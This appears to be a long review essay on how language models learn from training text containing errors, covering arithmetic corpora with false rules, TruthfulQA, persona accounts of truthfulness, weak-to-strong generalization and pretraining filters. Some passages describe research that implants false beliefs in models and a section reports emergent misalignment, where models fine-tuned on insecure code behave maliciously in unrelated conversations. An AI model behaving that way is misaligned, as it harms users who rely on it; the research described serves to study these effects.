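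| How the corpus chose the false answer | Share of the right answer (copying gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula using all the numbers | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.9% |

The formula using all the numbers involved no chance, but the models couldn't work it out, and the result was the same as with random errors. So errors that follow a rule can still act like random noise for a model that can't learn the rule. If that carries over to real text, a more capable model could learn patterns in people's mistakes that a weaker one misses, and so lose some of the weaker model's protection against them.

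With the one-digit rule, the share stayed between 43.1% and 44.7% in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. This doesn't establish that they preferred the false answer, because at 474 million parameters the right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the false answer used in the corpus. Much of the rest went to other false answers, so the models may have been less sure of the right one. The corpora also contained different problems, and the random and all-numbers versions drew on more false answers than the digit rules, so the fairest comparison is among the three digit rules. There, the share rises from 43% to 49% as the choice gets harder to learn.

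A consistent false rule might still be detectable if its results clashed with something else in the text. When Krestnikov built checking steps into the problems, the smallest models chose the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. At 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%. Krestnikov has not repeated this experiment with the aggregate share, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This is still the most hopeful result for records with shared errors. It suggests that training can penalize a false theory wherever the text also records a fact that contradicts it, though unsettled fields have few such checks.

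### Other experiments with conflicting facts

Krestnikov's controlled results come almost entirely from one family of formal problems, and the largest models were trained on less than half of their corpus. None of the corpora contained two rival theories of the real world, each with its own evidence and defenders. Other recent studies, which use different tasks and sometimes much larger models, mostly support the contrast between scattered and consistent errors.

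*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learned to add numbers of up to ten digits from correct examples and then trained on their own answers to longer and longer sums. The models still performed well when the researchers replaced up to 80% of the 19-digit answers with random numbers. Systematic errors, such as dropping a digit or being off by one, did more harm. The models' own mistakes also did more harm than random errors at the same overall accuracy. Further rounds of training made the models less accurate on the sums they had previously got wrong, although they often continued to improve on longer ones.

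A model can also learn the right rule without using it in its answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced up to 80% of those answers with random ones. Unlike Krestnikov's main corpus, theirs gave only one answer to each problem. The larger networks memorised the wrong answers, which corrupted their answers to new sums. But their weights also contained wave-like patterns that encoded the true rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly.

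So a model's answers can understate what it has learned from a bad record. But Liu and Lu trained for 200,000 passes over the data, which gave the networks every opportunity to memorise. They also knew from earlier mathematical work what form the solution should take, and a second method that didn't depend on this knowledge recovered less of the rule. Researchers in a field where nobody knows the right theory would have no such guide to which part of the network to keep.

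Much larger models can also learn consistent falsehoods, even when they have already learned the correct facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tens of thousands of documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all supported one false claim. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, including one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

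The models generally applied the false claims in related tasks, such as writing the software for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, but this only slightly reduced their reliance on most of the claims. Most of the false beliefs also persisted after a debate with another model that pointed out the contradictions.

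The main exception was claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This suggests that a large body of correct knowledge offers some protection against a consistent falsehood. Krestnikov's small models could not have had this protection. The experiment does not directly test training on an equal mix of right and wrong answers, because the model was trained on the false documents after its original training, and nothing at that stage contradicted them. The protection would probably be weaker in a field where the surrounding knowledge rests on the same mistake.

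Training a model on correct text may not undo all the damage from earlier training on false text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents and then on truthful corrections. The models went back to giving the correct fact when asked directly, but the decisions that depended on it did not recover. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. These models continued to say that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests. Testing only whether a model states a fact correctly can therefore miss errors in reasoning that depends on that fact.

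Real text may also contain clues that Krestnikov's self-contained problems lacked. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very simple transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model developed an internal signal separating the two, because identifying which kind of text it was reading helped it predict what came next. But such a signal does not necessarily make a model truthful. They also found that Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer a lower probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

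More pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to separate what is true from what only sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models first saw obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of improving steadily.

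## Popular misconceptions and the reliability of authors

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and OpenAI's model GPT-3 used to repeat this claim. Popular misconceptions are shared errors, similar to the consistent false rules that models mostly failed to reject in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The mathematics texts in that study gave no clues about who wrote each solution, but ordinary text often contains such clues. Someone who is wrong about knuckles may well be wrong about vaccines too, and may write differently from a medical expert, so a model could learn whose statements to discount.

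### Larger models that were less truthful

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wanted to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. They tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them first.

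Lin and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 avoided false statements on only 58% of their questions, even with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered, truthfully but unhelpfully, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

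Larger models did worse even when they only had to assign probabilities to ready-made answers, so the decline wasn't just due to small models saying little, which could have raised their scores because "No comment" counted as truthful. The researchers had also selected many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which could have favored wording that is hard for large models. But a different family of models showed the same decline with size, and when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The best explanation for most of the decline is therefore imitation, since the larger models were better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

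The trend later reversed. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the test's creators, reports that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. It attributes part of the improvement to post-training, because models without it scored well below chat models of similar general ability. But scores also seemed to rise with size among models that had only been pretrained, which is harder to explain. Larger models may be better at inferring that a careful writer would be answering such a question. The newer training text may also contain the test itself or more debunking of these myths.

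TruthfulQA can no longer settle this question, because its true answers are worded differently from its false ones. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, still separate the true answers from the false ones with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, so a model that tends to pick negative answers would have an advantage.

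Models still repeat some misconceptions. In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), language models answered an average of 44.8% of items about autism incorrectly, compared with 36.2% for people. The models did better than people on myths that the scientific literature has widely debunked, such as that screen use causes autism. People were better at rejecting misconceptions about social and emotional matters, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism and may have learned things from experience that the models could not learn from text. The averages may hide large differences between models, but the pattern is what one would expect if models mainly correct myths that have already been corrected in writing.

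### Inferring what kind of writer it is

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives the leading account of how a model separates true text from false. Reliable sources tend to resemble each other in style and agree on certain facts, so a model can treat them as a group, which the researchers call a persona. If a passage begins the way that group writes, the model lowers its loss by predicting that the rest will be true. Tom Cunningham's imitator adapts to one subject at a time, answering questions about astrology like an astrologer. In the persona account, a model can also carry its estimate of an author's reliability from one subject to another.

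Joshi and colleagues first tested this on Alpaca, a small chat model. They recorded its internal activations while it processed a TruthfulQA question, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier's accuracy was at most about 70%, which is modest because always predicting "false" would have been right roughly 60% of the time.

A fine-tuning experiment produced larger effects. Joshi and colleagues trained one copy of Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and another on false answers, then tested both on the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts. They also trained copies on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to check whether practice at answering questions was enough to produce these effects.

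| Training | Truthful answers on new TruthfulQA questions | Truthful answers on a separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 49% |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality can't teach a model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general. Training on 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the training relied on a distinction the model had already learned.

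That distinction may not be between reliable and unreliable authors, though. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer on TruthfulQA, so the model may just have learned to reject the premise of a question. On the separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness by only five points, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it by more than twenty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can make a model generally unreliable than that it can make one generally reliable.

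Joshi and colleagues then built an artificial version of the problem by training small transformers on equations labelled with their authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. Authors A and B usually used the true meanings of all four operators, and C usually used the false ones. Four other authors, D to G, used only three of the operators. For the fourth, the model predicted that G, who had mostly used true meanings, would use the true one, and that D, who had mostly used false meanings, would use the false one.

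The model had worked out both the true and the false answer. A classifier could recover the true answer from the model's activations at least 91% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever author the model was imitating. So inferring the author seems to help a model choose between answers it already has. This inference can't supply an answer that no author gives, and Joshi and colleagues accept that their account predicts failure in areas where the training text contains no true statements.

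Grouping authors also doesn't show which group is right. In a related experiment, two authors mostly used the true meanings and two mostly used the false ones. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have left the data statistically the same, so the model could learn from the equations that there were two groups, but not which one was right.

### An internal direction for truth

This kind of inference can work even when authors have no recognisable style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* used toy training data made of paired statements with no style. Each sequence had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes were correct with a fixed probability, and otherwise the researchers drew both at random. The accuracy of the first statement was therefore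 evidence of whether to trust the second.

The benefit of checking the first statement depends on the share of sequences that are true. Suppose that half are true and that there are N possible attributes, where N is large. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.5 and spreading the rest evenly. Its loss is 0.69 nats on true sequences and 0.69 + ln N on false ones. A model that checks the first statement can give the correct second attribute a probability of 1 after a true statement and spread its probability evenly after a false one, so its losses are 0 and ln N. Checking therefore lowers the loss by 0.69 nats in both cases. If 99% of the sequences are true, the average reduction is only about 0.06 nats.

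Even that small benefit was enough for a network to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones. In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true and the network had a single layer. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first statement. After about 7,500 batches, a single direction in its activations abruptly began to separate true sequences from false ones. Around the same time, its confidence in the correct attribute after a false statement fell.

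The network compares the attribute it has stored with the one in the text. It represents the two with opposite signs, so they largely cancel when they match. A standard operation called normalization then rescales the result to a fixed length. After a true statement, little remains except the prediction of the next attribute, so rescaling amplifies that prediction. After a false one, the uncancelled remainder takes up much of the length, so the prediction is weaker.

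Larger networks trained on simple English sentences followed the same two stages. The researchers also found a direction in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, that separated true from false sentences of one type with over 95% accuracy. After two false sentences, the model was about 4.6 times less likely to give the correct answer next than after two true ones. Pushing its activations towards the "true" side made the correct answer more likely again, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction. These results don't establish that Llama learned the direction in the same way as the toy network, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

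It is less certain that false statements cluster enough in real text to produce this effect. In a collection of 2,913 articles, pairs of events that annotators had marked as certainly false occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But annotators in this kind of work mark whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would count as containing two falsehoods. The figure is therefore weak evidence that false statements cluster.

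In the toy data, "true" also means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject. A model that learned such a direction from the biology of 1950 would probably have classified a paper reporting 46 human chromosomes as false.

### Style and popularity as substitutes for reliability

Li and colleagues found that their models favoured formal and well-spelled text, and they measured how strong this preference was. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each in different styles. After training on both, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper-style version the higher probability in 64% of comparisons with novel-style text and 61% of comparisons with social media style. It showed no preference between newspaper style and scientific report style. The results were similar when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style.

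They also attributed some biographies to two sets of invented newspapers. For some of the people, the training data contained other biographies that backed up one set more than the other. The model came to favour that set, even for people about whom it had no other evidence. This is a sensible way to choose between sources if the rest of the text is mostly right, but if the rest of the text shares an error, a source that repeats the error gains credibility.

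Later models also make little use of a source's reliability when given a new claim. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a different figure, and recorded how far the model changed its answer. The size of the change barely correlated with the site's popularity (0.07) or its reliability (0.03). Newer and larger models were better at moving towards accurate claims, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

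Part of the problem is that the models could judge a site's reliability with some accuracy but made little use of that judgment in their answers. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure of reliability, and the models then relied on those ratings much more. This experiment tested claims in a prompt, and a model might weigh its sources differently during training.

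### Narrow training that changes the whole character

If a model answers by inferring a character, then training it on bad answers in one area could change its behaviour everywhere. Alpaca's fall from 39% to 10% is an early example, though its false answers already covered many subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising case, known as emergent misalignment. They trained models on code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. In a typical test question, a user says they have had enough of their husband and asks what to do. A common explanation is that pretraining has already linked flawed code with a malicious or careless character, and the new examples bring that character out.

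The effect is less dependable than this explanation suggests. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes applying the same insecure-code training to versions of the open model OLMo 3 from different points in its pretraining. Some versions became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. The researchers conjecture that the model's internal links between code and character break and re-form.

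Another of their tests showed similar instability without any fine-tuning. They gave the largest OLMo 3 model about a hundred unremarkable facts about a historical figure, written as that person's answers to questions, and asked it to continue. When the figure was Hitler, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens of training onwards. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as his doctor's name, swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. So a model may recognise a character without consistently answering as that character would.

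These experiments make it plausible that a model trained on an unreliable record could become unreliable on other subjects too. They are weaker evidence about fields whose writers are sincerely mistaken. Code with hidden security flaws suggests malice or carelessness, but the biologists who reported 48 chromosomes were neither malicious nor unusually careless. Training on their papers might teach a model the wrong number without making it less truthful about anything else.

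### When no group of authors is reliably right

The persona account holds only if a model can recognise a group of authors who are right more often than others on many questions. Unsettled fields may have no such group. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts on which most experts agree, so their definition doesn't apply to questions that divide experts.

One version of their arithmetic experiment comes close to this situation. They changed authors A, B and C so that each was right about only two of the four operators, with little overlap. The training text still contained the correct meaning of every operator, but no author was right throughout. The model's predictions for the other authors varied widely between runs. It tended to predict that G, who had been right about all three earlier operators, would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar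 author in the training data was wrong about it. The model could not learn what a reliable author looks like from correct answers scattered among different authors.

Unlike these invented authors, philosophers form schools. A model can predict a good deal about a paper on the mind by inferring whether its author is a physicalist, who thinks that everything is physical, or a dualist, who thinks that the mind is not. This lowers its loss but doesn't show which camp is right. Li and colleagues found that models favour sources that agree with the rest of the text, so a model would favour whichever camp publishes more. Style would be little help, because both camps write formal, well-spelled papers. Nobody has tested this on philosophy, so the argument rests on experiments with invented biographies and equations.

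Ashkinaze and colleagues found that their models handled outside claims best on the question sets they already answered most accurately. If this pattern extends to unsettled fields, models will be worst at choosing between sources there, where the skill is most needed.

A model might still learn to recognise careful authors, though careful authors also disagree with each other. Someone who misstates an opponent's view in one paper is likely to do it again in the next, so tracking how carefully each author argues would help a model predict published replies.

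## Strong models taught by weaker ones

A model can work out which authors to trust only if it has several to compare, but it may have only a single source of answers that is less capable than the model itself. OpenAI researchers studied this case because people may one day have to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the people and trained much larger models on its answers. The larger models usually became more accurate than the small one, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. This result may not apply to models trained on a bad record, because the larger models may have learned the right answers before the experiment began.

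### How much of the gap a student closes

In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with good data, and called that result the ceiling.

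Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5, because the student has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes. If the ceiling were 90%, the same ten-point gain would give a PGR of only 0.33, so the measure reflects both how much the student improved and how much of its ability the weak labels left unused.

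The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different margins. The first tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. On these, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones.

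In chess, the models had to find the first move of a puzzle's solution. Students only somewhat larger than their teachers could recover more than 40% of the gap, but larger students recovered less, and students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none. Training a chain of models, each of which labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, worked better than training the last model directly on the first one's labels. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

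Students recovered only about 10% of the gap in preference prediction, and almost never more than 20%. Training them to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. This task is the most like an unsettled field of the three, since its labels record people's opinions of an answer. Burns and colleagues did not determine why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks.

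### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Training rewards the student for agreeing with its teacher even when the teacher is wrong. With unlimited examples, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would be an exact copy of its teacher, with a PGR of 0. The actual students had a limited number of examples, and when they were much larger than their teachers, their accuracy often rose and then fell before they had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 in preference prediction, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

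The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of the questions and its student agrees with it on 80%, the student must give the same wrong answer as the teacher on at least 10%. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by training the student partly on its own answers. Suppose the teacher says "no" and the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The method rounds the student's answer up to a definite "yes" and mixes it with the teacher's label. With the largest students, the student's answer eventually made up three-quarters of the mixture, so the target here would be a 0.75 probability of "yes" and the student would keep saying "yes". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised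 the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. The method helps if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher, but a student that had absorbed a field's shared error would only become more confident in it.

A student may also learn more than its answers show. On some of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a simple classifier on the student's internal activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student had seen any weak labels and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. But as with the networks that learned to add despite false sums, the researchers had to know what to look for.

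How much a student copies its teacher's errors depends heavily on how easily it can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this with classifiers for a set of science questions. The teacher had only the first part of a list of features. The student had the whole list, so it could reproduce every mistake, and it barely improved on its teacher. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than the labels it learned from. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, which suggests that it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

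In the most extreme test, they added to every question a sentence stating the teacher's answer, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence method it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. These results agree with Krestnikov's experiments on mathematics texts, in which models showed some resistance to scattered errors but almost none to a consistent false rule.

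### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a quantity rises in a straight line, and a teacher's predictions wobble around a line that is slightly too steep. A student that can only draw straight lines will fit the best one through those predictions, so it copies the excess slope but not the wobble. If the teacher's mean squared error is 5, with 4 from the wobble and 1 from the slope, the student's error is 1. The mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's, which researchers call the misfit, is 4, which equals the drop in error from teacher to student.

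*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proved a general version of this result for squared error. The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, plus a residual:

E(student) ≤ E(teacher) − M + ε.

The residual ε is zero when the student can represent the truth, any blend of two functions it can represent is also one it can represent, and training finds the representable function closest to the teacher's labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to other measures of error, including cross-entropy loss. The inequality doesn't imply that disagreement with the teacher is good in itself, because a student that answered at random would have a large residual as well as a large misfit.

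Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the condition about blends and worked out what the residual depends on. It disappears as the student's predictions approach the average prediction of all the teachers, trained on different samples of data, that could have produced that student. They proved that, in one kind of regression, making the student larger brings this about. The student then benefits much as it would from a vote among models whose errors are independent. The weakness is also the same, because a mistake that all those teachers would make remains in the average.

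The straight-line student did better because it was less flexible than its teacher. A strong student would be expected to be more flexible, but such a student can also avoid some of its teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives the example of recognising dogs in pictures, where the face is an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The teacher can't learn the hard clue, so it guesses at random when a picture shows only the tail. But many pictures show both, and the teacher usually labels those correctly from the face. A student with more capacity can learn from them what a tail looks like and then recognise dogs that its teacher misses. The effect requires enough pictures with both clues, and in the paper's experiments it vanished when the student trained until it fitted every label.

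Stopping training early can be enough by itself for a student to outperform its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses very wide networks that learn the broad pattern in a teacher's answers before they learn its errors. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, the student's error can fall at best to about the square of the teacher's, for example from 0.1 to 0.01. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher. Regularization, which penalises complicated solutions during training, can similarly protect a student whose teacher was trained with too little of it.

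A student may be able to outperform its teacher without starting with any advantage. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear models in which teacher and student had the same capacity and training method, with no regularization or early stopping. The student still outperformed the teacher when it saw an intermediate number of the teacher's labels, because fewer labels taught it too little of the truth and more passed on the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of language models in which additional labels from a teacher eventually eliminated the student's lead.

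In all these accounts, something prevents the student from copying its teacher completely, and most of what it fails to copy is error. The student would still copy an error that is as easy to learn as the truth.

### Why accuracy does not settle a teacher's value

A less accurate teacher can therefore be the better one. Another teacher might also have a squared error of 5, but with 1 from the wobble and 4 from the slope. A student that draws straight lines would then end up with an error of 4 instead of 1. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a teacher's value depends on the errors that remain after the student has learned from it. In their example, teachers with an average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest error. In a simulation, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy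 and their value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no structure and 0.34 when they did.

Li and Cai also show that comparing teachers with each other can't reveal an error they share. They describe two worlds in which each of two teachers gives the same answers and only the truth differs. A student trained on the first teacher's answers has an error 1 higher than the teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. For a student of the second teacher, the results are reversed. No number of unlabelled examples can show which world is real, so choosing between the teachers is a guess.

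A few correct labels can be enough to choose between teachers. The number needed grows with the number of teachers, not with the size of the student. These results concern squared error and students that learn linearly, and Li and Cai tested them only on artificial data. Still, they help explain why unsettled fields are hard to learn from. Comparing physicalists with dualists shows where they disagree but not what both have wrong, and philosophy has no agreed set of correct labels to check against.

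### Answers the student already had

The large models in these experiments may have learned the right answers in pretraining rather than overcoming their teachers' mistakes. The weak labels may only have shown them which task to perform. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining text contained questions similar to those in their science test. Their prompting results also support it. On many tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which suggests that they needed little teaching.

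In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of pretraining using versions of two open models saved as pretraining progressed, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each version to predict which replies people find helpful or harmless, using labels from a teacher model with about a billion parameters. Versions from early in pretraining, including the first 15 or so of Pythia, did not beat the teacher. Later versions did, and their accuracy then levelled off as pretraining continued.

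This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but not that it supplied the answers. Yao and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. A barely trained network has few useful features, so a classifier on top of one would probably do badly even with perfect labels. They also found that students did best when a simple classifier could already extract the relevant concept from the network, as expected when the student is itself a simple classifier. Awano and Suzuki (2026) support the objection more specifically in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they prove for small networks that training on weak labels can draw out knowledge from pretraining that is relevant to the teacher's task.

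Newer methods rely more explicitly on the student's knowledge. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the teacher's labels only for questions that the student predicts it will get wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents look for better methods, using a 4-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher. On chat preferences, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

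One of the agents' methods depended heavily on the answers the student gave before any training. It worked on mathematics but failed on computer code, where those answers were much poorer. Another of their best methods improved a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see how each scored against the correct answers, so their search for methods depended on an answer key even though the student's training did not.

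If prior knowledge fully explained why strong models outperform their weak teachers, weak-to-strong generalization would offer little to a field in which no source had the answer. Biologists in 1950 could have labelled any number of statements about human cells, but a model trained on their papers would not have learned that those cells have 46 chromosomes, so the labels could not have elicited that fact. In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues had also trained the teachers on correct answers, which nobody could do for a teacher of philosophy.

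One alternative is to train a model on the few easy questions that a field has settled and hope that it improves on the hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess, fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without the training. Large models did better on language tasks, often scoring well on the full test after training on easy examples.

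The best reply to the objection is that a student needs a good way of representing the examples, but not the answers themselves. Burns and colleagues tested this with DINO, a family of image models that learn from pictures without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. After training on AlexNet's labels, one DINO model scored 60.7% (a PGR of 58%) and a larger one scored 64.2% (a PGR of 42%). Neither had seen the names of the classes in pretraining, but both had learned which pictures resemble each other, and this helped them correct some of AlexNet's mistakes.

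The theoretical results support the same conclusion. The students studied by Oh and colleagues and by Oliveira and Paquette had no pretraining, yet they could become more accurate than their only source of answers. Yao and colleagues accept that this can happen under particular assumptions, and argue only that pretraining is the main cause in language models. Some evidence also suggests that teachers contribute knowledge of their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of language models, and Li and Cai cite it as showing that the gain depends on both the teacher's accuracy and how well the teacher's and student's knowledge complement each other.

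On this view, a model trained on an unsettled field would not need to have read the right conclusions. It might have learned from mathematics and law what a circular argument looks like, and philosophers' uneven verdicts on one another's arguments might be enough to get it to apply that ability to philosophy. None of these experiments tested this possibility. When a student had no stored answers, its teacher was still right often enough to indicate the truth, and the teacher's errors were harder to learn than the truth.

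Human teachers may not meet that second condition. The students in the language experiments had no special training in imitating smaller models, and the largest students were the worst at copying the smaller models' mistakes. But pretraining on human text teaches a model in detail how people think and where they go wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that a very capable model trained on human judgments might simply predict what a person would say. It would be in much the same position as the students whose questions stated the teacher's verdict.

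## Removing bad text before training

Before pretraining, developers filter out much of the text they collect. Filtering works well against spam and garbled pages but does much less against well-written text that is wrong, because most filters select documents by what they resemble and cannot check whether their claims are true.

### How filters judge a document

The simplest filters are fixed rules. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) lists rules that remove documents that are in the wrong language, have odd punctuation or contain certain keywords. These rules can catch advertising, broken pages and some of the scanning errors in old books, but they don't check whether a document's claims are true.

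Other filters learn from examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure. Developers pick a small set of documents they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or popular explanations from the forum Reddit, and train a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier gives every page a score between 0 and 1, and developers keep the top-scoring fraction. If r is how many times more probable a page is in the good set than on the web at large, an ideal classifier's score is

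score = r/(1 + r).

A page that is three times as probable in the good set as in the rest of the web scores 0.75. "Quality" here means resembling the chosen examples and differing from the rest of the web, so a false page can score well if it is written like an encyclopedia article. The 2025 survey also cites evidence that classifiers discard good text in dialect and colloquial language.

A language model can also rate pages directly. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, developers had a large Llama 3 model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running that model over the whole web would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller one to reproduce its ratings.

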